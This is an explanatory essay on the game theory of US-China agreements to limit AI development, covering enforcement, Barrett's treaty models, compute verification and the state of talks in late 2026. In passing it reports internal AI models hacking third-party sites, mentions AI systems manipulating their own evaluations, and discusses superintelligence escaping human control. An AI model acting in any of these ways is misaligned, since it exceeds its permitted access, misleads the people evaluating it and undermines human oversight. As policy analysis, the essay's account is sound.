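# Self-enforcing and third-party-enforced international agreements as models for AI restraint

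## What it means for an agreement to enforce itself

As with any treaty between powerful states, no higher authority can make the parties to an agreement limiting AI development keep their word. If a firm breaks a contract, a domestic court can rule against it and have its property seized. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved accept its jurisdiction, and it cannot enforce its own judgments. That power lies with the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each hold a veto. In 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply with a judgment that Nicaragua had won. China rejected a tribunal's 2016 ruling against its claims in the South China Sea, and nobody forced it to comply. If these two countries, which lead the world in AI, promise each other to hold back, they will need a reason to keep that promise other than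 enforcement by a court.

A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party prefers to join and keep, given what the others will do if it does not. Such an agreement can still involve punishment. A state may respect a limit only because it expects its rival to start racing again as soon as it cheats. The agreement is still self-enforcing if the rival does the punishing itself and its threat is what game theorists call credible, meaning that the rival would want to carry it out when the time came. The alternative is enforcement by a third party, which is a body or power other than the injured party that can impose a penalty on a violator.

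### Joining an agreement and keeping it

Participation is whether a state joins an agreement and stays in it, and compliance is whether a member does what the agreement requires. A treaty can do well on one and badly on the other. If its terms are strict and its penalties harsh, the members may comply fully while the states that most needed restraining stay outside. If a treaty requires only what states were already doing, all of them can join and will comply.

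The two problems are linked because most treaties let a member withdraw, and a penalty for members no longer applies to a state that has left. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A state can also stay out to free ride, which means benefiting from the others' restraint without restraining itself. The members can try to bring it in by offering a side payment of money, technology or access in return for taking part. The economist Scott Barrett built his theory of environmental treaties around free riding and the question of when a coalition is stable, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

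### Three tasks of enforcement

An agreement needs someone to detect a breach, someone to judge it, and someone to punish it. These tasks have long been separate in arms control. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), an economist's model of a pause in AI development, takes the division from a 1989 US government assessment of how to verify START, the treaty that cut American and Soviet strategic nuclear weapons. That assessment distinguished between collecting information, evaluating whether cheating would matter strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time.

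Each task can fall to the parties or to an outsider, and existing agreements mix them in different ways.

| Agreement | Who detects a breach | Who judges it | Who punishes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| START | each party, with satellites and inspectors | each party, after talks in a joint commission | each party, by rearming or quitting the treaty |
| World Trade Organization | the injured member | a panel that the organization sets up | the injured member, with tariffs that the organization authorizes |
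| Non-Proliferation Treaty | inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency, alongside national intelligence services | the agency's board of governors | the UN Security Council, unless a permanent member vetoes |

Agreements therefore range from self-enforcing to third-party-enforced. START is near the self-enforcing end. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is nearer the other end, though punishment still depends on a handful of governments with their own interests. Trade law falls in between because an outside body judges disputes, but the injured country enforces the ruling itself by raising tariffs.

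An outside judge can be useful even if it has no power to punish. A government that judges its own case is tempted to allege a violation when it wants an excuse to leave the agreement, and its rival knows this. A finding from a body that neither side controls makes it harder to pass off an excuse as a grievance. Detection alone, however, achieves little. Gan points out that even if monitoring reveals a country's secret advance, that country can still be better off than if it had complied.

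### The payoff table

Whether a state would comply without any punishment depends on what it stands to gain by cheating. A simple game illustrates this, in which two states each either restrain their AI development or advance. The table shows each state's payoff, given its own choice and the other's.

| | The other restrains | The other advances |
|---|---|---|
| **This state restrains** | C = 2.5 | S = 0.6 |
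| **This state advances** | T = 3.2 | R = 1.0 |

C is the payoff if both restrain themselves, T the payoff to a state that advances alone and unanswered, R the payoff if both race, and S the payoff to a state that waits while the other advances. The numbers come from Gan, who builds them out of a few assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and full control of the strategic position is worth another 4. The countries split that control equally if they both pause or both race; a lone advancer takes all of it. The chance of an AI catastrophe, which wipes out everything, is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Developing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The arithmetic is then:

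- C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Gan writes that no evidence guides the values for survival and control, and the catastrophe probabilities are also illustrative. The useful part of the example is the order of the four payoffs, because it determines which game the two states are in.

### The prisoners' dilemma

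With these numbers the states are in a prisoners' dilemma, a game in which T exceeds C, so that each side gains by advancing whatever the other does. If its rival holds back, a government gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by holding back. If its rival advances, it gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by holding back. It therefore advances in either case. The rival reasons the same way, so each gets 1.0 when both could have had 2.5 by holding back.

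The same numbers show why participation and compliance need separate tests. Both states would gladly sign a treaty that worked, since it would lift each of them from 1.0 to 2.5. Having signed, each would gain a further 0.7 by cheating on a partner who kept faith. So a government can be quite sincere in wanting the agreement and still be a bad bet to keep it. (The test for joining is this easy only because there are two states, and a refusal by either leaves both racing. In a treaty with a hundred members, a state that refuses may expect the other ninety-nine to carry on without it, and then free riding looks much better than 1.0.)

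An agreement in this game has to lower the expected payoff from cheating from 3.2 to at most 2.5, which is what a state gets by complying. The usual fear is a breakout, a usually secret advance past the agreed limit that is meant to secure a lead the others cannot undo. The response window is the time the others have to respond before that lead is secure. If they discover the breakout within that window and resume their own development, the cheater ends up in the race and gets 1.0. The threat to resume is credible in the example because a state that discovers it has been waiting alone would rather race and get 1.0 than keep waiting and get 0.6. The rest of Gan's model deals with how likely discovery has to be and how long the window stays open.

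### The assurance game

If only T changes, to 2.0, a state that expects its rival to hold back does best by holding back too, since 2.5 is more than 2.0. A state that expects its rival to advance still does best by advancing, since 1.0 is more than 0.6. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt. Because C exceeds T, each side restrains itself if it is confident that the other will. The older name, stag hunt, comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them may run off after a hare.

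Let p be a state's estimate of the probability that the other side will restrain itself. The expected payoff is 2.5p + 0.6(1 − p) from restraint and 2.0p + 1.0(1 − p) from advancing, so restraint is better when p is above 4/9, or about 44 percent. In the prisoners' dilemma, a state does better by cheating even if it is certain that its rival is complying.

An assurance game can still end in a race, because mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable outcomes. Neither government would gain by cheating on a partner it trusted, but two governments that each think the other has only a 30 percent chance of showing restraint will race. Such a race is much easier to prevent than one in which each side would gain by cheating, because inspections that reassure both governments are enough, without any threats.

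T could fall without anyone punishing anyone if the technology itself is dangerous enough. With Gan's other inputs unchanged, T falls below C once the chance that a lone advance ends in catastrophe passes 34 percent, up from 20 percent in the example. (S also falls, to about 0.46, but this does not affect the order of R and S.) Which of the two games applies therefore depends partly on how risky AI is, a factual question on which governments may well disagree. Restraint fails if even one state still expects to gain by advancing alone. If one state has a T of 3.2 and the other a T of 2.0, the first will advance, and the second, expecting this, will advance too.

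Public arguments about an AI slowdown often leave unclear which game the speaker has in mind. On September 8, 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He was comparing R with S, and that comparison holds in both games. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a think tank, offers two readings of the remark. On the hopeful reading, Chinese cooperation would change the American calculation, as in an assurance game. On the gloomy one, it would change nothing, as in a prisoners' dilemma.

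Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, writes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is sufficiently confident that the other is constrained too. In an assurance game, that confidence would also be enough to make restraint rational. Wagman does not rely on it alone and asks for an agreement under which cheating can be detected and hurts the cheater. This requirement makes sense if the payoff from cheating while the other side complies (T) might exceed the payoff from mutual restraint (C), which seems the safer assumption to design for.

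### What an AI limit would restrict

The parties need to define "advance" and "restrain" concretely before anyone can detect a breach. They could limit the capability of AI systems, the research that improves them, or the compute (chips and data centers) used to train and run them.

People worry about what AI models can do, but capability is hard to limit by treaty because a developer learns what a model can do by testing it after it exists. The tests can also mislead. Wagman wants the two countries to agree in advance on early warning signs, including increasingly sophisticated attempts by AI systems to manipulate their own evaluations. She proposes negotiating the conditions for slowing development instead of setting a permanent limit on its speed. If agreed indicators showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than the safeguards, specified development steps would slow down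 or stop before anyone reached it. Research is even harder to observe, since an improved training method may amount to a few pages of code and some people who understand it.

Compute is the usual object because inspectors can count it. Very few manufacturers make advanced chips, which sit in large buildings and draw a lot of electricity. The EU's AI Act of 2024 already uses compute as a stand-in for capability, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project that Gan uses as a test case, relies on compute for most of its verification. The United States and China would declare their compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centers, and training runs would take place only in audited clusters. The plan would also make research more transparent.

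An inspector who finds the declared number of chips in the declared building learns how much a country could train but little about what it is training, because the same hardware serves customers, trains stronger models and runs safety research. As methods improve, a fixed amount of compute can also train a more capable model each year, so a compute cap becomes less restrictive unless the parties keep lowering it.

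### How things stood in December 2026

By September 2026, the most prominent calls for restraint came from within the AI industry. According to the Center for American Progress, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter urging the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The letter did not define the mechanism. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then publicly called for pacing within companies, among companies and governments, and eventually worldwide, including China. OpenAI and Anthropic had both halted training of new models in July, after internal models hacked third-party sites, and had largely restarted once they strengthened their safeguards. Neither had adopted a formal pause when the think tank wrote in September.

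The talks between governments produced less than the letter asked for. At a Washington summit in late September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents and a date for further dialogue, but made no major breakthrough (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When the two met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but neither side has explained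 how that will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). In the same week, Washington tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centers abroad (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). As of early December, no binding agreement between the two countries limits training compute, capability or research. The incident channel helps with detection at most, and only as far as each side reports its own accidents. No one is responsible for judging or punishing a breach. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

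## Barrett's theory of treaties without an enforcer

If nobody can force a state to join a treaty, the number of members depends on what each state gains by joining or staying out, and the diplomats who draft the terms have to allow for that. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, treated the lack of an outside enforcer as the essential feature of treaties on shared resources and worked out what such treaties could still achieve. He used one model of states deciding whether to join and another of members who deal with each other repeatedly and can punish a cheat. In both models, when many states share a resource, a treaty can do little to improve on what they would have done without one.

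Barrett was writing about pollution, where restraint means cutting emissions. His logic applies whenever a state bears the burden of its own restraint while every state shares the benefit.

### When a coalition is stable

Barrett's test for joining a treaty came from research on cartels. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1983 paper by d'Aspremont and others on price-fixing. A firm outside a cartel benefits from the high prices without limiting its own sales, much as a state outside a climate treaty benefits from the cleaner air. Economists call an agreement internally stable if no member gains by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining.

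The tests depend on how states behave once membership is settled. Barrett assumed that members together choose whatever gives them the highest joint payoff, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself. If a member leaves, the remaining members choose again on the same basis. Any loss to the state that left comes from the smaller group finding it worthwhile to do less, not from an attempt to hurt it.

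### The linear model

The simplest version of the model has N identical states, each of which chooses whether to restrain itself. Each state that does so bears a cost c and gives every state, including itself, a benefit b. Because c is greater than b but less than Nb, a state acting alone would lose by restraint, although the world as a whole would gain. *A simple dynamic climate cooperation model* (Kováč and Schmidt, 2019) uses this form of the game, and *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) uses a slightly more general one.

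Suppose that k states sign. If they all restrain themselves, each gets kb − c, and if none does, each gets nothing. They will therefore restrain themselves only if kb is at least c. The stable size is the smallest whole number that is at least c/b. A smaller group would do nothing, and any member of a larger group could leave knowing that the others would continue to restrain themselves.

With a hundred states, b = 1 and c = 3.5, four signatories each get 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. If one left, the other three would each be giving up 3.5 for a benefit of 3, so they would abandon restraint. The state that left would then drop from 0.5 to zero, so it has reason to stay. With five signatories, each gets 1.5. If one left, the other four would continue because restraint would still be worthwhile for them. The state that left would lose the benefit of its own restraint, which is 1, but would no longer give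 up 3.5. It has reason to leave because it would get 4 instead of 1.5.

If the cost rises to 89.5 and nothing else changes, ninety states sign.

| | c = 3.5 | c = 89.5 |
|---|---|---|
| States that sign | 4 | 90 |
| Payoff to each signatory | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Payoff to each outsider | 4 | 90 |
| Total for all 100 states | 386 | 945 |
| Total if all 100 restrained themselves | 9,650 | 1,050 |
| Share of the possible gain | 4% | 90% |

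The narrow treaty leaves 9,264 units of benefit unrealized, and the broad one leaves 105. Almost no states sign when the burden of restraint is small relative to its benefit to the world, but almost all sign when the burden is nearly as large as the benefit. Kováč and Schmidt credit Kolstad and Toman with naming this pattern the "Paradox of International Agreements": large coalitions are usually stable only when cooperation adds little. A long list of signatures is therefore weak evidence that a treaty is changing what states do.

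The paradox concerns the gap between what a treaty achieves and what it could achieve, so the treaty with the most members does not always add the least. In the table, the ninety-member treaty produces more in total than the four-member one. The linear model gives its largest total at a cost of about 50, when half the states sign and the treaty yields about half of the possible 5,000. In every case the signatories gain little. Because the group is only just large enough to act, a member's payoff can never reach b, the value of a single state's restraint, and nearly all of the benefit goes to outsiders.

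This makes signing a game of chicken, in which each state wants the treaty to exist but wants other states to be the members. Because the states are identical, the model does not determine which ones sign, but Barrett shows that the order of decisions matters. If states commit one after another, the early ones declare that they will stay out, leaving the last few to sign. There is also a second kind of stable outcome, which Kováč and Schmidt call trivial. With c = 3.5, a treaty with two members does nothing, and a third signature would not change that, so no state has a reason to add one.

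### The quadratic model and its corrections

Real states can choose how much to restrain themselves. In *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), Barrett gives an example with ten states that each decide how much pollution to cut, at a cost that rises with the square of the amount. Without a treaty, each state cuts 40 units and gets a net benefit of 3,800. If three states sign, each of them cuts 120 units and gets 4,600, while the seven outsiders still cut 40 and get 6,200. A fourth state would get only 5,600 by signing, less than it gets as an outsider, so it stays out. The treaty raises world net benefits from 38,000 to 57,200, about 12 percent of the possible improvement, since full cooperation would bring them to 200,000.

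Leaving has a milder effect here than in the linear model. If one of four members quits, the other three lower their cuts from 160 units each to 120, because each has one fewer partner to take into account. The FAO report explains why this response cannot hold a large group together. When one of many members leaves, the rest have little reason to change their cuts, so their only credible response is a small one, which does not outweigh the savings from free riding.

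The 1994 paper used a richer version in which the benefit of each further cut also declines, making both benefits and costs quadratic. Barrett also let the signatories move first, knowing how the outsiders would respond. Depending on the costs and benefits, a stable treaty could have anything from a few members to all N. Large treaties arose when full cooperation was hardly better than no treaty.

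Some of those large treaties turned out to be physically impossible, because their members would have had to cut more pollution than they produced. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2006), in *Stable International Environmental Agreements*, restricted the model to cases where emissions stay above zero and solved it exactly. With more than four states, they found only one stable size, which is two, three or four members, and at that size the signatories' welfare is close to its lowest. Rubio and Ulph (2006) objected to leaving out the cases in which emissions reach zero. They built the limit into the model and found that large coalitions can still be stable when emissions reach it. The two papers disagree about how large a stable treaty can be, but neither shows that a large one would achieve much.

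*Stable IEAs when countries choose emission and abatement separately* (Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza, 2022) explains why the size of the coalition matters so little. When a coalition moves first, its members have two opposing incentives. They have a reason to pollute less because they take account of the damage they do to one another. They also have a reason to pollute more, because outsiders will respond by polluting less and so take on more of the burden. In a small coalition the second incentive is stronger, and members pollute more than outsiders do. At some larger size the two incentives cancel out, and everyone behaves as they would with no treaty. The smallest stable coalition is close to that size. Cheaper technology for cutting pollution raises that size, so more states sign, but with technology that cheap they would have made most of the cuts anyway.

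### How far the result depends on its assumptions

Coalitions are small in Barrett's joining model because a departing state expects the others to adjust and carry on without it. Grabisch and colleagues contrast this with a rival tradition, associated with Chander and Tulkens, in which a single departure ends the whole agreement. A state then gains nothing by leaving, so a treaty among all states can hold. Models of farsighted states fall between the two. In these, states consider whether their own exit would lead others to leave, and larger coalitions than Barrett's can also hold.

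Kováč and Schmidt get a large coalition by making one change to Barrett's model. If too few states turn up, the others can postpone signing and negotiate again in the next period, whereas Barrett's states have only one chance. If all hundred states in the first example expect a full treaty and one refuses, the other ninety-nine could sign without it and get 95.5 each in every period, or wait one period and get 96.5 each from then on. If they are patient enough, they wait, and the state that refused gains only a delay. With these numbers, a full treaty holds as long as states discount the future by no more than about 1 percent per period. That rate is plausible if a period is a few months of climate diplomacy, but much less plausible for a technology that may change a great deal during a few months of talks. The model also assumes that states are bound once they sign, so it does not cover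 cheating.

Technology can also change the result. According to Diamantoudi and colleagues, Barrett showed in 2006 that a treaty among all states can be stable if it funds research with increasing returns, and other economists have found that states may join to share a benefit that outsiders do not get. Barrett's pessimism applies most directly to treaties that require only restraint and benefit every state, whether or not it signed.

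### Compliance as a repeated game

So far, the analysis has assumed that signatories keep their word. Barrett tested whether they would by making the game repeat forever. The harshest agreement uses the grim strategy, in which every state restrains itself until one cheats, after which no state restrains itself again.

In the payoffs used earlier, a cheat gets T once and R in every later round, while a state that complies gets C throughout. Let δ be the discount factor, which is how much a payoff in the next round is worth compared with the same payoff now. Complying is at least as good if C/(1 − δ) is no less than T + δR/(1 − δ), which simplifies to

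δ ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

The numerator is what a state gains by cheating for one round, and the denominator is how far its payoff then falls. Gan's payoffs describe a single contest, but if they stand for one round of a repeated contest, the threshold is 0.7/2.2, or about 0.32, so a state only has to value the next round about a third as much as the present one.

This condition does not require much patience. In the ten-state pollution example, the threshold in the FAO report is one half, whatever the number of states. In the linear model with a hundred states and c = 3.5, it is below 0.03. A round here lasts as long as the other states take to notice a breach and respond. In *On International Cooperation*, Harstad (2024) points out that a state that cheats can expect the others to keep their promises until they observe the breach, which can make compliance harder to secure than participation.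 Even so, with Gan's payoffs and a discount of 10 percent a year, the threat would deter cheating unless the others took nearly eleven years to respond.

If patience were all that mattered, any number of states could hold each other to a treaty. Economists call results of this kind folk theorems. Barrett objected that they show cooperation to be possible in so many cases that they do not explain why states sometimes fail to cooperate.

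### Punishers who would rather forgive

The grim strategy's threat is weak because carrying it out hurts both states. With Gan's numbers, after one state cheats, both are supposed to race forever and get 1.0 per round, when they could start again and get 2.5. The cheat can propose a fresh start and its victim has every reason to accept, so a state that foresees this has little to fear from the threat. *The Theory of Full International Cooperation* (2004), a working paper from the Norwegian climate research institute CICERO, loosely states the principle that nobody will carry out a punishment that hurts all the players.

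An agreement is renegotiation-proof if the states that have to punish a cheat would not, as a group, prefer to let it off. This is stricter than the ordinary test of a credible threat. The grim strategy passes the ordinary test, since no single state gains by holding back while all the others race, but it is not renegotiation-proof because the states can talk to each other and agree to stop racing.

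Barrett's solution was a strategy known as Getting-Even. A state restrains itself unless it has cheated less often than another state, in which case it advances while the cheat holds back. With Gan's payoffs, a state that cheats once gets 3.2 in that round and 0.6 in the next, when it is punished. Its total is 3.8, compared with 5.0 for complying in both rounds. The victim gets 3.2 in the punishment round, more than the 2.5 it would get by forgiving at once, so it wants to carry out the punishment. A patient cheat would rather accept one round of punishment and return to 2.5 per round than keep racing.

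With more than two states, punishing a cheat can leave the punishers worse off than forgiving it. While the cheat alone restrains itself, each of the others gets b. If they forgive it and everyone returns to restraint, each gets Nb − c. They will punish only if b is at least Nb − c, so N can be at most 1 + c/b. With c = 3.5 and b = 1, four states can sustain full cooperation but five cannot, because each punisher would get 1 instead of the 1.5 it could get by forgiving. In a group of a hundred, each would get 1 by punishing and 96.5 by forgiving.

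Barrett found that having only a few members do the punishing, to spare the rest, does not work. The members who go on restraining themselves bear the full burden of doing so while fewer states provide the benefit, so they would rather forgive the violator. Payments between members do not solve the problem.

Barrett had thus proved an old conjecture of the economist Mancur Olson that only a "small" number of states can sustain full cooperation, and had shown that "small" is not a fixed number (the final version appeared in *A Theory of Full International Cooperation*, Barrett 1999). The limit rises with the cost of restraint (c) relative to the benefit each state gets from one more state's restraint (b). With b = 3 and c = 4 the limit is two states, and with b = 1 and c = 149 it is 150. This sharpens the earlier paradox. States will punish a cheat only if full cooperation is worth no more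 to each of them than b. If it is worth more, they lose too much by suspending it, even for a round, and a would-be cheat can work that out.

Apart from rounding, the limit of 1 + c/b equals the stable size from the joining model. Barrett used this match to address a dispute among scholars of international law and politics. Abram and Antonia Chayes had argued that states mostly keep their treaties because they feel bound by them, and that formal sanctions hardly matter. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that compliance is high because most treaties ask for little. Barrett assumed that the Chayeses were entirely right and every signatory keeps its word, and found that this adds no members in the linear model. In his words, "Once free-riding has been deterred, compliance enforcement comes free of charge." The most a member can do by cheating is what it would do if it had left,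 so a threat strong enough to keep it in is also strong enough to stop it from cheating.

That holds when everyone sees every action and the future counts almost as much as the present. Harstad's point about delay has more force where a state can cheat in secret, because a hidden violation may go on for years, whereas a withdrawal is public from the first day. Barrett got around the limits of his model by bringing in threats from outside it, such as the trade sanctions in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. Carrying out such threats hurts the punishers less than giving up the benefit that the treaty exists to provide.

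### Applying the theory to AI

With two states, the linear model always gives full participation, because the cost c lies between b and 2b and the stable size is therefore two. If the United States and China were the only countries that mattered, Barrett's main obstacle, free riding, would disappear. The problem of compliance would remain, because Barrett assumes that signatories comply.

The model also assumes that the two states are identical, but a country that is ahead may see less reason to sign. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats the decision to enter an AI treaty as another round of the same game, with one side more likely to win the race. The leader refuses if it is confident enough of winning, values the win highly and thinks a catastrophe unlikely. But the paper finds plausible values at which a state with an 80 percent chance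 of winning would join, and the laggard could offer the leader concessions to persuade it to join.

A third capable state would bring free riding back. If c is 1.5 times b, two states sign and the third keeps developing. The linear model assumes that each state's restraint adds the same benefit, so two states out of three secure two thirds of the total. That assumption may be wrong for AI. If one unrestrained developer can cause the catastrophe or take the lead, restraint by the other two may achieve very little. They would then drop the treaty as soon as the third refused to sign, and the third would have more reason to sign because it could no longer free ride on them. Such a treaty would either include every capable state or collapse, unlike Barrett's pattern, in which a few states sign and the rest free ride.

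The repeated interaction in Barrett's theory is harder to apply to AI. Pollution builds up over decades, and if a country cheats on a climate treaty one year, others can punish it the next. *Why I think pause is impossible*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that every proposal for a coordinated pause needs the game to continue indefinitely, and that with superintelligence it would not. If a breakout gave one state a decisive lead, the others would have no later chance to punish it. The essay also concludes that no rational state could choose to pause, but this follows only if a breakout is very likely to succeed.

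Gan's payoffs give a rough estimate of how likely a successful breakout must be before the threat fails to deter cheating. Suppose that a state that cheats either secures its lead before the others respond and gets 3.2 in every later round, or ends up in the race and gets 1.0. A very patient state cares only about the long-run average, and it will comply if cheating yields no more than the 2.5 it gets from mutual restraint. The average from cheating reaches 2.5 when the chance of success is about 68 percent. Above that, even a very patient state would cheat, and an impatient state would cheat at lower odds. The figure is only as reliable as Gan's invented numbers, but it shows that the threat can still work under a moderate risk of breakout, provided the response window is long enough to keep the risk moderate.

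Getting-Even could fail even if the others catch the cheat in time. To make amends, the cheat would have to stop developing AI while its rival advanced alone for as long as the violation had lasted. In Barrett's model, making amends means a round of poor payoffs, after which everything returns to normal. But a government that had cheated because it believed a lone advance could be decisive would be giving its rival the same opportunity, and it might well prefer to keep racing.

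## The view that shared danger is enough to keep states to a limit

Several writers think that a treaty on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would hardly need punishment. They argue that the technology is dangerous enough to put every state in an assurance game, with T lower than C, so a treaty would mainly have to reassure each government about what the others were doing.

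### An argument from the racers' own premises

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make the most detailed case for this view. They borrow two premises from people who want the United States to race: that the first state to build a superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely humans are to lose control of a superintelligence, but they argue that racing is a mistake if both premises are true. Anyone who rejects either premise also loses the reason for racing.

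For the premise about military advantage to hold, the new system would have to bring a sudden jump in capability, because rivals could keep pace with gradual progress or interfere before it was complete. The system would also have to defeat a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. Katzke and Futerman find three dangers in a race for such a system.

One danger of racing to build superintelligence is war. A nuclear-armed rival that learned of the project would regard it as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centers and chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. A state could escape this risk if its rival did not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then the rival would not be racing and there would be nobody to beat. The state could try to keep the project secret, but the buildings,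 power use and supply chains would probably reveal it. The rival might also decide not to attack because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no time to spare for safety. Good security does not solve the problem either, since a rival that cannot keep up by stealing the research has more reason to attack.

Another danger is loss of control. A system that could overpower a superpower's armed forces could also overpower those of the country that built it. The sudden jump in capability would leave little time to develop ways to control it, and competition would draw money and researchers away from that work.

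Even if a state avoided war and kept control, the few people in command of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as their country had over the rest of the world. Katzke and Futerman direct this point at Americans who want to win the race for the sake of democracy. The point is less convincing as a general reason for T to be low, because a ruler who expects to be in command may count the extra power as a gain.

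A racing state has to get past all three dangers, so the total risk can be high even if no single danger is very likely. If the state loses everything by failing at any of the three stages, a 13 percent chance of failure at each is enough to bring the total risk to 34 percent, the level at which T falls below C with Gan's numbers.

War differs from the other two dangers because it depends on what the rival does. If a government holds back for fear of a strike on its data centers, a threat of punishment is keeping it to the limit. Katzke and Futerman accept this, writing that "the specter of such conflict may be enforcement enough" once leaders understand the danger. But they see no need for a formal commitment to use force, such as the one Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Time* in 2023, when he urged states to be willing to bomb rogue data centers. If the rival would do nothing in response,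 only the risks of losing control and of upheaval at home would deter a state.

### How confident a state would have to be

Katzke and Futerman call the resulting game a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. In their example, C is 10, T is 2, R is 1 and S is 0. (Their printed table swaps T and S, which contradicts their own definition and would make restraint the best choice whatever the other side did.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They conclude that an agreement could survive with verification that is far from perfect, and that it doesn't need strong enforcement because a state would break it only if it believed the other was doing so.

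The low figure depends heavily on S, since the required confidence rises from 11 percent to 72 percent if S is −20 instead of 0. Katzke and Futerman also assume that a state concerned with survival ranks being at a rival's mercy as low as human extinction.

In another example with a similar result, the United States believes it has a 90 percent chance of controlling a superintelligence if it builds one. If it waits, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as extinction. Building therefore carries a 10 percent risk of the worst outcome and waiting carries a 20 percent risk, so it builds. For waiting to be the better choice, an agreement would have to make the United States more than 90 percent confident that China would not build one. If building carried a 50 percent risk, just over 50 percent confidence would be enough. Loose verification is therefore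 adequate only for governments that think racing is extremely dangerous.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates how dangerous a lone advance must be for its expected payoff (T) to fall below that of mutual restraint (C). It sets C at zero and compares the gain from winning with the loss from an AI that kills everyone. If the gain and loss are equally large, T falls below C when the chance of disaster passes 50 percent. The threshold drops to 10 percent if the loss is nine times the gain, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times the gain.

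The post is correct that these thresholds do not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, so fear of losing cannot turn an assurance game into a prisoners' dilemma. But the more a state fears losing, the more confident it must be that its rival will hold back. Suppose disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. At a 10 percent risk of disaster, a state would have to be certain of its rival's restraint. At 20 percent, it would need 44 percent confidence if losing were as bad as winning is good, and 71 percent if losing were five times as bad. An agreement that is possible in principle can therefore still fail because neither side is sure enough of the other.

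### The same game without superintelligence

The legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, likewise conclude that mutual restraint at the frontier of AI is the rational choice for both countries. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, reach the stag hunt by a different argument, which does not involve superintelligence. They write that the parties in a race compete for something that only one of them can have. AI models are different, since anyone can download and run the models that the Chinese company DeepSeek releases openly without preventing others from doing the same. The "stag" that the two countries can catch only together is commercial gains and the avoidance of mistakes, such as escalating a crisis because each side overestimates the threat from the other.

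These are good reasons for the two governments to talk, but they do not show that C exceeds T. Two countries can run the same model and still compete for a military lead, which is valuable because the other side lacks it. Babic and Wong in effect deny the premise of decisive advantage that Katzke and Futerman borrow. Babic and Wong's argument works if there is little to win, while *The Manhattan Trap* works if there is a great deal to win at terrible risk. Neither covers a government that expects a large advantage at moderate risk, and for that government T may well exceed C.

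### RAND's model of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, models this middle ground. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. In the model, two identical countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. One of them is certain to develop AGI first. That country receives an amount, A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B.

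If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, less than one half. Whether one country accelerates or both do, each suffers the same harm, h. The table gives the general payoffs and an example with A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25.

| | Formula | h = 1 | h = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (both at baseline) | (A + B)/2 | 6 | 6 |
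| T (accelerates alone) | (1 − x)A + xB − h | 7 | 5 |
| R (both accelerate) | (A + B)/2 − h | 5 | 3 |
| S (baseline while the other accelerates) | xA + (1 − x)B − h | 3 | 1 |

A country that accelerates alone improves its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, and coming first is worth A − B more than coming second. The expected gain is therefore (0.5 − x)(A − B), or 2 in the illustration. If this gain exceeds h, the countries are in a prisoners' dilemma. If h is larger, they are in an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Despite the report's title, the model allows for both games, and it does not determine how large the harm is.

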